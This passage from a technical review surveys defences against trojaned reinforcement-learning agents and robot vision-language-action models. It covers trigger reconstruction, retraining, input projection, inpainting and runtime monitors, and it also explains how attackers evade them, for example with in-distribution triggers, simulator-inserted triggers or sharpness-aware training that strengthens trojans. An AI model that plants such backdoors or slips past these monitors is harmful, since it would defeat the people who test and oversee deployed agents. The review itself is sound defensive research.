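| You Shall Not Pass | 52.8% | 48.2% | 16.5% | 46.7% |
| Run to Goal (four-legged) | 49.7% | 44.2% | 22.5% | 43.1% |

Resetting the units was essential in some tasks. Without it, the retrained StarCraft team won only 6.7% of games when the trigger was present. BIRD also worked against an attacker who penalised large weights to avoid creating conspicuously active units, raising the Space Invaders score with the trigger present from 170 to 512.

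These are strong results against the attacks of the time (TrojDRL, BACKDOORL and a similar attack on teams). But the central assumption, that a trigger raises the agent's estimated value, doesn't hold for every attack. SleeperNets usually lowers the value of triggered states, so a search for higher values should move away from the trigger. Daze gives the agent no extra reward for obeying the trigger. Later attacks have defeated BIRD. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that a supplier can withhold the value function or attach one from a clean agent.

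Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *PolicyCleanse*, also follow detection with an unlearning step, for trojans that an opponent's moves activate.

### SHINE: learning from failures

Some defenders have no clean environment but do have recordings of an agent that has started to fail. In *SHINE*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2024) use these recordings to identify the trigger. They assume it has already appeared, so the method can only prevent further damage. They report that 20 failed episodes are enough.

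SHINE first finds when the agent went wrong. It fits a model that predicts each episode's result from its individual steps, then picks out the steps that contributed most to failure. To find what the agent was reacting to at those steps, it looks for a mask that hides as much of the observation as possible without changing the agent's action.

Suppose a trojaned Pong agent moves down whenever a grey patch appears in a corner. The agent still moves down when SHINE hides the ball and both paddles, but does something else when SHINE hides the patch, so the mask keeps the patch visible. SHINE then averages the visible pixels over many such frames to reconstruct the patch. For image triggers, it discards a reconstruction that covers too much of the observation, for example more than 5%.

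The defender then retrains the agent where it operates, with the trigger still appearing from time to time. SHINE uses the reconstruction to sort the observations into clean and triggered ones, and solves

$$\max_{\hat\pi} L_\pi(\hat\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\hat s}[KL(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi)] \le \epsilon, \quad \mathbb{E}_{s}[KL(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi)] \le \epsilon$$

Here π is the old policy, π̂ is the new one, and L estimates the new policy's return in the operating environment. The first limit applies to an average over all observations in that environment and keeps the updates small enough for the estimate to be reliable. The second covers only clean observations and preserves the agent's original skill.

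Yuan and colleagues prove that an ideal version of this retraining can't lower the return in the operating environment. They also prove that the return in a clean environment changes by at most a constant C times the largest KL divergence on any clean state.

The guarantee rules out a lower return when the trigger is present, but it doesn't ensure that the trojan is removed. The algorithm also limits the average divergence over sampled states, while the proof requires a limit on the largest divergence. In the standard form of such bounds, C is proportional to γ/(1 − γ)², which is 9,900 for a discount factor of 0.99, so the bound allows a large change in return even when the divergence is small.

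The experiments are more informative. "Plain retraining" below means further training in the operating environment without reconstructing the trigger:

| Task | Operating environment: before | Plain retraining | SHINE | Clean environment: before | Plain retraining | SHINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| Space Invaders | 108 | 639 | 833 | 685 | 723 | 835 |
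| StarCraft team (QMIX algorithm) | 19.6% | 82.6% | 99.1% | 99.6% | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 17.9% | 27.8% | 48.2% | 49.8% | 38.4% | 49.5% |
| Run to Goal (four-legged) | 16.2% | 37.6% | 52.4% | 52.0% | 51.0% | 52.9% |

Plain retraining recovered most of the lost performance in Space Invaders and StarCraft. Fine-tuning in a clean environment did almost nothing for Chen and colleagues' agents, so much of the improvement from plain retraining probably came from having the trigger in the training data. Reconstructing the trigger helped most in Pong, where plain retraining made little difference and also worsened the agent's normal play.

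SHINE had little effect on agents that never had a trojan. In Space Invaders, for example, their score in a clean environment rose from 836 to 838. A customer could therefore use SHINE without first proving that a trojan exists.

SHINE looks for a trigger with a fixed shape and position, whereas BIRD's reconstruction can change from one state to the next. Chen et al. and Yuan et al. tried to train agents with triggers that moved around the screen, but these attacks were weak, so they provide little evidence of how either defence would perform against a strong one. Retraining also has to take place in an environment that doesn't reward the trojan. If the operating environment is a simulator with Daze built in, SHINE's retraining would punish the agent for disobeying the trigger, just as the original training did.

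### The TrojAI mitigation rounds

Reese and colleagues report how the TrojAI programme tested trojan removal on image classifiers and language models whose triggers the evaluators knew. The best method for image classifiers, from the research institute SRI, used a separate network trained on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them trojaned. This network compares a suspect classifier's internal activations on a new image with those on 300 reference images. One version rejects suspicious images, and another corrects the activations so that the classifier can give the right answer.

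| Method | Attack success, trojaned models | Accuracy, trojaned models | Accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting images | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 or 0.97 |

Reese and colleagues give the best score as 0.94 in their text and 0.97 in their table. The lower figure is probably right. If the models started with attack success and accuracy near 100%, and half were clean, the trojaned models would score 0.93 × 0.96 = 0.89 and the clean ones 0.98, an average of 0.94. The same calculation reproduces the published scores for the other two methods.

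It also suggests that weight pruning was hardly worth doing. Because half the models were clean, leaving every model alone would have scored about 0.50. Pruning scored 0.52 and cut the accuracy of clean models by about half.

The two better methods block or correct the trojan's effects while the model runs but leave the trojan in the weights, so anyone who uses the weights without the extra network will still have a trojaned model. Both methods also require a large collection of similar models with known trojans. In a separate test of the method that corrects the effects, using reference images from a different domain raised the attack success rate from 17.8% to 29.0%.

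Results were worse in the language-model round, where the best entry scored 0.52 and left an average attack success rate of 66%. The leaderboard averages imply that about 57% of the models had trojans, so an entry that left every model unchanged would have scored about 0.43. The scores are also consistent with a starting attack success rate of roughly 80%. If so, the best method removed less than a fifth of the trojans' effect.

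Other teams tried to change the weights more thoroughly than ordinary fine-tuning does. Selective Amnesia (SEAM) first retrains the model on clean examples with random labels until it forgets both its normal task and the trojan. It then restores the normal task using a small set of correctly labeled examples. Random labels make most of the model's answers wrong, which produces large gradients even if the model already fits the clean data. A unit that never activates on clean data would still be left unchanged. Another method, ETF-FT, replaces the final layer with a fixed, symmetrical set of weights and fine-tunes all the earlier layers on a small clean dataset.

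Reese and colleagues call both methods promising, but conclude that removing a trojan completely without harming normal performance is an unsolved problem. Existing methods can reduce the threat, but a defender can't be certain that nothing remains. The evaluators could calculate the fidelity score because they had the real triggers, whereas a customer testing a repaired model usually has a reconstruction of them at best.

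### Training methods that weaken or strengthen trojans

Networks that learn for a long time from changing data, as agents do, can gradually lose their ability to learn. Developers counter this with "plasticity interventions", such as resetting idle units and limiting the size of weights. Some of these resemble the removal methods above, so they might also damage trojans.

In *Angel or Demon*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested seven interventions against four attacks, including TrojDRL and SleeperNets, on nine control tasks. Including combinations of interventions, the study covered 14,664 cases. The interventions were active while the attacker was planting the trojan, so the results show whether they hinder planting, not whether they can remove a trojan afterwards.

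They made little difference when the attacker poisoned an agent's training from the start. The effects were larger when the attacker took a finished agent and trained a trojan into it. In that setting, six of the seven interventions tended to weaken the attack, in two main ways:

- **Disrupting the trojan's connections.** Weight clipping cuts back any weight above a limit. Trojans tend to depend on a few unusually large weights, so clipping damages them. ReDo resets units that are idle in the normal task, some of which may serve the trojan. Shrink & Perturb slightly reduces all weights and adds noise. The last two had only mild effects.
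- **Making triggered and normal states look more alike to the network.** Spectral normalisation, layer normalisation and weight decay do this by different means. Training on one kind of state then changes the response to the other, and the two behaviours interfere.

Weight clipping reduced attack success the most, by an average of 17.46%, but it also reduced performance on the normal task by 20.19%. If these are proportional changes, the fidelity formula gives about 0.14. The ReDo result is the closest evidence here on pruning idle units in an agent. However, an attacker who is still training can rebuild whatever the resets destroy, so resets might work better after the attacker has left.

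The seventh intervention, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), made trojans stronger. At each update, SAM finds the small change in the weights that would increase the loss most, and calculates the gradient there instead of at the current weights. This steers training towards weights where small changes increase the loss only slightly. Ma and colleagues argue that rare triggered examples cause sharp increases in the loss, so SAM gives them extra influence and makes the trojan more stable. On three robot tasks, SAM raised the attack success rate from 17.8% to 32.6% and the normal-task score from 0.745 to 0.814.

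Combining SAM with interventions that weaken trojans when used alone made the trojans even stronger. The most effective combination, SSW, had an attack success rate of 41.8% and a normal-task score of 0.915. Ma and colleagues suggest that the other interventions first free up parts of a trained network and spread the trojan over more connections, and that SAM then stabilises the result. A developer who combines several of these methods to improve performance could therefore strengthen a trojan.

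A trojan that tolerates small changes in the weights might also be harder to remove by fine-tuning, but the experiments don't test this. SAM may also make the trojan harder to notice during training. Ma and colleagues found that planting a trojan usually causes abnormal swings in the sharpness of the loss, and they propose using these swings as a warning sign. But SAM reduced that sharpness to an average of 2.11% of its usual level.

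## Cleaning the trigger out of what the agent sees

A trojan does nothing until its trigger reaches the model, so a defender can clean the input instead of changing the weights, which can damage the model. In *TrustVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) fine-pruned a trojaned OpenVLA model, and it could no longer complete any of 500 ordinary episodes. Cleaning the input also suits customers who can't afford to retrain a model or can't access its weights. But the trojan stays in place, so the defender has to remove the trigger every time it appears, usually without knowing what it looks like.

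### Projecting observations onto normal variation

The numbers in an observation rarely vary independently. *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses this dependence to filter out triggers. The defender runs the policy in an environment without triggers, records what it observes, and computes the directions in which the observations vary. After deployment, the defence removes everything outside those directions from each new observation and passes the rest to the policy.

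Suppose a cart observes three numbers: the speed of its left wheel, the speed of its right wheel and its forward speed, each measured as a difference from its usual value. The forward speed is always the average of the two wheel speeds. The defender records four clean observations: (4, 2, 3), (2, 4, 3), (−4, −2, −3) and (−2, −4, −3). Their covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together, is

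$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j} s_j s_j^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 8 & 9 \\ 8 & 10 & 9 \\ 9 & 9 & 9 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvectors of this matrix are the directions of variation, and the eigenvalues are the variances along them:

- (1, 1, 1), where everything speeds up together, has a variance of 27.
- (1, −1, 0), where the cart turns, has a variance of 2.
- (1, 1, −2), where the forward speed disagrees with the wheels, has a variance of 0.

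The defender keeps the two directions with some variance. They span a plane that contains every clean observation, which Bharti and colleagues call the safe subspace. Now an attacker adds the trigger (1, 1, −2) to the observation (4, 2, 3), which becomes (5, 3, 1). Projection measures how far this point lies from the plane and moves it straight back:

$$(5,3,1) - \frac{(5,3,1)\cdot(1,1,-2)}{6}\,(1,1,-2) = (5,3,1) - (1,1,-2) = (4,2,3)$$

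The policy receives exactly what it would have received without the trigger. Clean observations already lie in the plane, so projection doesn't change them.

Real observations usually vary at least slightly in many directions, and the defender has to decide how many to keep. If the cart's defender kept only (1, 1, 1), the observation (4, 2, 3) would become (3, 3, 3), and the policy couldn't distinguish a left turn from a right one. Keeping all three directions would leave the trigger in the observation. Bharti and colleagues found in experiments that keeping too few or too many directions lowered the return. They recommend looking for a sharp drop in the variances and keeping only the directions before it.

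### The guarantee

Bharti and colleagues prove a limit on how much return an attacker can still cost the agent. If an observation has D numbers and the defence keeps d directions, then

$$V^* - V_{\text{san}} \le \frac{L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\sum_{i=d+1}^{D}\lambda_i} + \varepsilon$$

V\* is the return of the best policy in the clean environment, and $V_{\text{san}}$ is the return of the defended policy under attack. The λs are the variances in the discarded directions, and L limits how quickly the policy's action probabilities can change as its input changes. The last term, ε, covers the error from estimating the directions from a limited sample. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of clean observations n satisfies

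$$n \ge \frac{C\,d\,B^2L^2K^4\lVert\Sigma\rVert^2}{\delta_*^2\,(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2}\left(D + \log\frac{2}{\delta}\right)$$

Here δ\* is the gap between the smallest variance the defender keeps and the largest the defender discards, B limits the average size of triggered observations, K describes how often clean observations take extreme values, and C is a constant. A small gap makes the kept directions hard to separate from the discarded ones, so the defender needs more data.

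The proof splits the lost return into three parts. The first arises because projection may discard some useful detail even without an attack, and it gives the square-root term. The second is the loss the trigger would cause if the defender knew the safe subspace exactly, which is zero because projection would then delete the trigger. The third comes from having only an estimate of the subspace.

The theorem assumes that the trojaned policy is optimal when the trigger is absent and that its action probabilities change smoothly. It also assumes that clean observations stay within a bounded range along the discarded directions. The crucial assumption is that the trigger lies entirely outside the safe subspace. As long as it does, the attacker can choose a different trigger at every step, based on everything that has happened so far.

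The bound is too loose to guarantee much about a particular agent, so the theorem is more useful for explaining when projection works. The proof takes rewards between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.99 no policy can have a return above 100. The square-root term is multiplied by 10,000 × L, so even slight variation in the discarded directions can push the bound above 100. For ε = 10, the factor D/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) comes to a million clean observations for each number in the observation, before the other constants are included.

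### Results on two Atari games

The experiments needed far less data. In Boxing, the agent reads 32 numbers from the console's memory. One unused number is always 0 in normal play. The trigger sets it to 255, which makes the agent walk up to its opponent and let itself be hit. In Breakout, the agent receives four images totaling 28,224 pixels, and a 6-by-6-pixel square near the top left makes it stop moving.

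Once the defender had enough clean observations, the agents' return under attack recovered to normal in both games. Bharti and colleagues show this only in plots, based on four trials of five episodes for each setting. They tested up to 24 clean observations in Boxing and 36,864 in Breakout. The difference makes sense because the defence kept 24 directions in Boxing and about 20,000 in Breakout, and n observations can span at most n directions.

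Both triggers were easy to remove. The defence kept every direction with a variance of at least 10⁻¹⁰, so it removed only directions that practically never vary in clean play. The Boxing trigger was the simplest possible case because it used a memory value that is always 0 in clean play. A defender could have protected that agent by ignoring every input that never changes.

Projection can also be slow with images. The computation at each step grows with D², which is about 800 million for Breakout, and first finding the directions takes time proportional to D³. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors* (Bentham's Gaze, 2024) lists the long computing time as a drawback.

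### Triggers inside normal variation

Suppose the attacker adds (2, −2, 0) instead. The observation (4, 2, 3) becomes (6, 0, 3). The forward speed is still the average of the wheel speeds, so the point lies in the plane and projection doesn't change it. Yet the wheel speeds now differ by 6, and in the clean data they never differed by more than 2. Projection removes only unfamiliar directions, so a trigger that produces an abnormal value in a familiar direction survives.

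A trigger can also lie partly inside the plane. If the attacker adds (2, 2, −1), projection removes (1, 1, −2) and leaves (1, 1, 1), which may be enough to activate the trojan. *ORAN-DEFEND* measures this with the ratio

$$\eta = \frac{\lVert \text{Proj}_{E^\perp}\Delta \rVert}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

where Δ is the trigger and the numerator is the length of the part outside the safe subspace. The ratio is 1 for a trigger that projection removes completely, 0 for one it doesn't touch, and about 0.82 for (2, 2, −1).

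*ORAN-DEFEND* applies projection to programs that manage mobile networks, whose observations contain eight measurements over 20 time steps. It reports that the defence restored 100% of the return against its versions of TrojDRL, SleeperNets, BadRL and Q-Incept. However, the researchers removed the part of the trigger inside the safe subspace before running these tests, so the result follows almost directly from the algebra of projection. All four attacks also shared the same underlying trigger, so the tests provide little evidence of how well projection handles different triggers.

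When the trigger overlapped with normal variation, recovery fell as η fell. The defence also raises an alarm when its linear projection moves an observation further than it moves 99% of clean ones, so the false-alarm rate should be about 1%. Against overlapping triggers, the alarm did no better than chance, even though the observations contained enough information for a nonlinear classifier to separate triggered from clean ones perfectly.

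In-distribution triggers are a natural way to exploit this weakness. In Randomized LavaWorld, for example, the trigger is a cross of five lava squares. Each of those squares contains lava in some clean layout, so a large enough clean sample varies in all five directions, and the safe subspace also contains the cross. Attacks published by Rathbun and colleagues in 2025 reportedly defeated both projection and BIRD, the method that reconstructs triggers from an agent's values.

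### Where the clean observations come from

Projection needs observations collected where the defender is sure no trigger appears. Bharti and colleagues suggest that someone who downloads a driving policy could test it for a few days in an enclosed facility. This works if the attacker has to be present to show the trigger, but not if the simulator inserts it.

Suppose a simulator with Daze shows the Boxing trigger on 1% of steps, and the defender uses the same simulator to collect "clean" data. The trigger then adds a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 × 255², or about 644, in its own direction. The defence kept every direction with variance above 10⁻¹⁰, so it would keep the trigger as part of normal play. The defender can't delete the triggered observations first without knowing the trigger. Raising the cutoff might remove the trigger, but it would also remove ordinary visual details that are equally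 rare.

A defender with a real robot can record observations in a closed room, where the simulator's developer has no influence. But Rathbun and colleagues point out that people use simulators to avoid running expensive experiments on hardware. The recordings also have to cover everything the robot might meet. If they contain no pedestrians, a defence based on them may partly erase pedestrians from what the robot sees.

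### Replacing suspect observations with predictions

A trigger inside the normal range may still be out of place at a particular moment. If the cart was driving straight a tenth of a second ago, a sudden reading of a sharp turn is suspicious. To catch such inconsistencies, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Recover Triggered States*, train a small network to predict each observation from the previous observation and action. If the actual observation differs from the prediction by more than a set threshold, the policy acts on the prediction instead.

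A prediction can be numerically close to the truth and still lead the policy to a different action. The network therefore trains on two errors at once:

$$\lVert s_t - T(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \rVert + \lVert a_t - \pi(T(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})) \rVert$$

T is the prediction network and π is the trojaned policy. The action term penalises predictions that make the policy act differently than it did on the real observation. For one agent, adding this term raised the average error in the predicted observation from 0.17 to 0.31 but cut the error in the resulting action from 0.35 to 0.08.

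Chen and colleagues trained the network on 50,000 clean steps and tested it on Hopper, the simulated hopping robot. They attacked two versions of the agent, taken after 500,000 and 800,000 training steps. The trigger appeared on one step, or two consecutive steps, out of every 20:

| Condition | Score, earlier agent | Score, later agent |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1,523 | 2,994 |
| One-step trigger, no defence | 1,247 | 998 |
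| One-step trigger, full defence | 1,516 | 3,113 |
| Two-step trigger, no defence | 112 | 64 |
| Two-step trigger, defence without the action term | 113 | 679 |
| Two-step trigger, full defence | 1,341 | 3,085 |

The action term mattered most when the trigger lasted two steps, because the second prediction starts from the first and errors build up. The 1.41% loss of reward under attack reported in the paper's abstract is an average of small gains for the later agent and a 12% loss for the earlier agent under the two-step trigger.

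An attack of two steps is also short. If the trigger stays in view for longer, the defence has to keep predicting from its own predictions, and the agent soon has almost no current information about its surroundings. The experiments don't test this, although many of the attacks described earlier keep the trigger in view for much longer than two steps.

Chen and colleagues report neither a false-alarm rate nor the added delay. The delay is probably small, since the network has only two hidden layers of 256 units. False alarms could be a bigger problem outside a simulator. If someone pushes the robot, its next observation will differ sharply from the prediction, and the defence may replace an accurate reading with a prediction that doesn't account for the push.

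### Finding the trigger and painting over it

Robot policies built on pretrained models take in photographs of cluttered scenes, which are hard to predict pixel by pixel. TrustVLA uses the model's internal signals to look for a small region of the image with an abnormal effect, and paints over it. The defender needs access to these signals and some clean episodes, but doesn't retrain the model.

Like other models of this kind, OpenVLA divides an image into patches and represents each one as a *token*, a list of numbers that the layers of the network update. At every layer, TrustVLA feeds each token into the part of the model that normally scores possible output words. It converts the V scores, $z_1$ to $z_V$, into a measure of uncertainty:

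$$u = \frac{V}{S + V}, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{V}\left(e^{z_k} + 1\right)$$

The value is close to one half when all the scores are very low and approaches 0 as they rise. In a normal scene, uncertainty differs from patch to patch. Fu and colleagues found that triggers made uncertainty low and nearly uniform across the image in the later layers, but more varied than usual in the first layer. TrustVLA combines five such statistics into one risk score and sets the alarm threshold from clean episodes.

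When the alarm goes off, the defence searches for the cause:

1. It lists patches that receive more attention in the later layers than in the network as a whole. Attention is the weight that the model gives to one token when it updates another.
2. It groups these patches into small candidate regions, each covering at most 16 of the 256 patches.
3. It hides each region in turn and recalculates the risk score. A region qualifies only if hiding it brings the score back below the threshold.
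4. It chooses a region that lowers the score a lot for its size, and fills it in to match the surroundings.

If no region qualifies, the system reports a problem instead of repairing the image. The third step is important because a model also attends to the objects it is supposed to handle. In a separate ablation, choosing regions by attention alone gave an average success rate of 74.0% under attack, compared with 88.4% for the full search.

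Fu and colleagues tested the defence on OpenVLA with BadVLA, which makes the robot fail when it sees the trigger, and INFUSE, which hides a trojan in parts of the model that later fine-tuning hardly changes. Without a defence, the robot completed no tasks when the trigger was present. With TrustVLA, it completed most of them:

| Suite | BadVLA, no trigger | BadVLA, trigger | INFUSE, no trigger | INFUSE, trigger |
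|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 98.2% | 97.6% | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| LIBERO-Object | 99.0% | 90.6% | 98.0% | 97.4% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 97.8% | 88.6% | 95.0% | 93.4% |
| LIBERO-10 | 92.8% | 84.0% | 92.4% | 86.6% |

Compressing the images or adding noise to them had no effect on either trojan. TrustVLA's remaining failures under BadVLA come mostly from choosing the wrong region. When the researchers gave the defence the trigger's true position, the average success rate rose from 90.2% to 96.1%.

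The alarm went off in none of the 2,000 clean episodes for each attack and missed 11 of the 4,000 triggered ones. The clean episodes came from the same simulated tasks as the calibration data, so a robot in a changing workplace would probably have more false alarms. In a smaller test on saved measurements, increasing the number of clean calibration samples from five to 40 reduced the false-alarm rate from 17.2% to 2.5%.

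Monitoring added an average of 6 to 21 milliseconds to each request for an action, which normally takes a little over 100. With the trigger present, the average delay was 16 to 50 milliseconds, although the search ran on only 3% to 8% of these requests. The defence perhaps reuses a region it has already found. If monitoring takes the same time with and without the trigger, each search takes about 0.4 seconds. A robot arm can usually wait that long, but a car at motorway speed would travel more than ten metres in that time.

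On a real robot arm running π0.5, the trigger was a purple wooden block. The defence restored most of the robot's normal success on both tasks, although on the strawberry task the trojaned robot was unreliable even without the trigger:

| Task | No trigger | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, TrustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put strawberries in a bowl | 17 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Place and stack blocks | 28 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

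An attacker who knows about TrustVLA could train the trojan to keep the internal signals looking normal. Fu and colleagues tried this with two settings on LIBERO-Spatial, and the alarm still caught all 50 triggered episodes in each. But a determined attacker would try many more settings and might also attack the search, and Fu and colleagues don't claim that the defence would withstand that.

### Rebuilding suspicious parts of the image

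Several of the same researchers developed a related defence called Bera. In *When Attention Betrays*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that triggers hardly changed attention in a model's early layers but drew it away from the task in the later ones. Bera marks a patch as suspicious only if its token is unusually far from those in successful clean episodes and the patch belongs to the group that receives the most attention in one of the middle or later layers.

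The distance is

$$s_j = (b_j - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (b_j - \mu)$$

where $b_j$ is the token, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the clean tokens. Dividing by the covariance makes a deviation count for more in directions where clean tokens rarely vary. Unlike projection, this measure also grows when a token goes too far in a familiar direction, so it could catch something like the cart's (6, 0, 3).

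Bera then hides the suspicious patches and rebuilds them with a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in missing parts of images from what surrounds them. The defender trains this network on images from the robot's tasks and leaves the robot's policy unchanged.

Li and colleagues tested Bera on real robots with two models, four tasks and 30 trials per condition. In the main tests, the trigger was a checkerboard that covered 10% of the view, and the attacker's target was a dangerous movement, such as hitting a table. Bera cut the attack success rate from 90–97% to 3–13%. Normal task success fell by at most one trial in 30.

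Stopping the attacker's movement doesn't always let the robot do its job. On the model DexGraspVLA, the robot completed its original task in 66.7% to 83.3% of triggered trials, with an average of 74.2%. When it had to lift a cube, for example, it made the attacker's movement in 10% of trials, completed the task in 70%, and did neither in the other 20%. The paper describes one result as a rise in recovery from 6.67% to 83.33%, but the lower figure is for a competing defence, and the table has no figure for an undefended robot.

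The paper reports no false-alarm rate or delay. Normal task success is only an indirect check on false alarms, because a robot may still succeed after the defence needlessly rebuilds part of the background.

A red bottle cap was harder to remove than the checkerboard or a circular block. Li and colleagues attribute this to the cap fitting in with the scene. An attacker could even use an object that the robot needs for its task. If the trigger is the mug the robot has been asked to pick up, painting over it would block the trojan but also hide the mug.

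## Watching the agent's behaviour and overriding it

If the trigger is a mug that the robot has to pick up, the defender can watch the robot's behaviour instead of altering the image. A monitor runs alongside the agent, checks for signs that the trojan has been activated, and, if it finds any, replaces the agent's action with a safer one.

Any defence of this kind needs a signal, a threshold, a fallback and enough time. For the warehouse cart that turns into the shelving when it sees an open green umbrella, the signal could be how sharply the cart steers, the threshold an angle it rarely exceeds in normal driving, and the fallback braking. The defence works if the cart can stop before it reaches the shelving. Braking is safe for a slow cart, but a car on a motorway or a robot in mid-stride needs a better fallback.

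### How false alarms add up

If a monitor raises a false alarm on 1% of normal steps, it will average five false alarms in a 500-step episode, which lasts 50 seconds for a robot that makes ten decisions a second. If the alarms are independent, the chance of an episode without any is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. An operator who will accept one false alarm in 100 episodes needs a rate of about one in 50,000 steps.

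The monitor could wait for two alarms in a row before it acts. If false alarms were independent, this would cut their expected number from 5 to about 0.05. In practice, an unusual but harmless scene lasts for several steps and can set off an alarm on each of them, so the improvement would be smaller. Waiting also gives the trojan another step to do damage.

It matters whether researchers count false alarms per step or per episode. A rate of 3% per episode may be tolerable, but 3% per step would mean an average of 15 false alarms in a 500-step episode.

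### Unusual activity inside the network

In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) began with a trigger that projection can't remove, a missing brick in Breakout. The trojaned agent's score didn't recover even when the defence used 32,768 clean observations. The researchers suspected that a trigger that looks ordinary on the screen might still cause unusual activity in the policy network.

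A detector that monitors activity inside the agent's neural network was tested in the maze from Ashcraft and Karra's experiment, where the trojan makes the agent step into lava when the lava squares form a cross. Many of the network's 256 units responded differently to the cross than to the goal. The detector records the activity of 64 units over 10,000 clean episodes and treats the lowest 2% and highest 2% of values as unusual. It then counts the unusual values in a new episode and raises an alarm if there are too many.

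This version detected 92% of the episodes with a trigger and raised a false alarm in 3% of those without one. The best area under the curve (AUC) was 0.98, although the paper's introduction gives 0.96. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Both rates are for whole episodes. By design, about 4% of normal values count as unusual, which is two or three of the 64 units at every step. If the count runs over the whole episode, a long episode without the trigger could set off the alarm. Vyas and colleagues don't report how soon the alarm goes off. They collected 3,219 samples from 1,000 triggered episodes, so the cross was probably in view for only about three steps each time. They suggest that a car hand over to a human operator, who would need much longer than that, but they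 didn't test any fallback.

### Scoring one step at a time

A monitor that judges each step separately has a better chance of acting in time. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) does this without access to the policy's weights, using only the agent's observations and actions.

Their signal comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches a variance to each prediction. The variance is small for inputs close to the examples used to fit the model, and large for unfamiliar ones. In the simplest case, with a single noise-free example at distance d, the variance is

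$$1 - e^{-d^2/\ell^2}$$

where ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. A step at half that distance has a variance of 0.22, and a step at twice that distance has a variance of 0.98.

To use PolicyGuard, the defender first runs the suspect agent for 20,000 episodes in a clean environment. A recurrent network summarises each step and the steps before it, and a Gaussian process learns to predict the episode's final reward from these summaries. After deployment, PolicyGuard scores each new step using only the variance of the prediction.

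The model needs complete episodes as input, but a running agent's current episode is unfinished. PolicyGuard therefore joins the steps so far to the endings of recorded normal episodes. It calculates the current step's variance with each ending and averages the middle half of the results. In the experiments, 64 recorded episodes were enough.

Guo and Huang prove that triggered steps should get higher scores than normal ones. But the proof assumes that triggered steps lie further from the clean examples, which is most of what a defender would want to know. The experiments are better evidence. They cover TrojDRL's patches in three Atari games and BACKDOORL's opponent moves in four contests. Guo and Huang also tested "hard-coded" trojans, in which an ordinary if-statement switches from a normal policy to a separate failing one. The table gives average AUCs. STRIP is a defence for image classifiers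 that they adapted to agents, and it needs the policy's action probabilities:

| Defence | Patch, trained trojan | Opponent's moves, trained trojan | Patch, hard-coded | Opponent's moves, hard-coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard | 0.856 | 0.859 | 0.868 | 0.878 |
| SHINE | 0.819 | 0.796 | 0.826 | 0.810 |
| STRIP | 0.900 | – | 0.482 | – |
| PolicyCleanse | – | 0.718 | – | 0.503 |

PolicyGuard did about as well on hard-coded trojans as on trained ones, because its score doesn't depend on how the agent came to misbehave. SHINE also did well, but it needs the whole episode before it can assess any step. PolicyGuard's results are less consistent than the averages suggest. For the four-legged race, the paper reports an AUC of 0.766 in the main test but above 0.85 for every trigger length in a separate test.

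An AUC of 0.86 still allows many errors. Against Q-Incept in Pong, PolicyGuard detected 75.3% of triggered steps and raised a false alarm on 10.1% of normal ones. In a 500-step episode with four triggered steps, those rates would produce about three correct alarms and 50 false ones.

A monitor can wait briefly for confirmation before overriding the agent, because Guo and Huang found that their trojaned agents needed at least seven harmful steps in Atari, or ten in the contests, to fail. They tested the monitor only on the first four steps after the trigger. If errors were independent, requiring alarms on four steps in a row would cut the 50 false alarms to about one in every 20 episodes, but it would catch the Pong trojan within those four steps only 32% of the time.

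PolicyGuard has no fallback of its own, so Guo and Huang suggest combining it with a safe default action or with SHINE. They don't give its delay in absolute terms, only that it was about 9% faster than SHINE and slightly slower than STRIP. Detection got much worse when they added random noise with a magnitude above 0.2 to the observations, which could be a problem for robots with poor sensors.

### Correcting a persistent drift

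Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, combine a monitor with a fallback. Their signal is the probability that the policy gives to each action. From clean runs, the defender records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each action's probability. The score for a later step t is

$$BDS_t = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \left(\frac{p_{t,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2$$

where $p_{t,k}$ is the probability of action k. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero.)

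Suppose an agent chooses between left, stay and right, with average probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and standard deviations of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. A step with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 is one standard deviation from the average for each action and scores 1.5. If a trojan pushes the probabilities to 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, the score is about 30.

The averages combine all situations, so the score can't show whether an action suits the current one. A car that seldom brakes would score high when it brakes for a child, and a trojan whose target action is already common might score low.

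BehaviorGuard sets its threshold so that 5% of clean steps exceed it, and acts only once five steps in a row have exceeded it. A clean episode of 500 steps has 25 steps above the threshold on average. If these were independent, a run of five would occur in about one episode in 7,000. If one unusual stretch produced all 25 in a row, the guard would be active for 21 steps.

While active, the guard has a 50% chance of replacing each of the agent's actions with the most common action at the same step in the clean runs. On step 137, for example, the replacement is whatever the agent did most often on step 137 of those runs, regardless of where the ball or the opponent is now.

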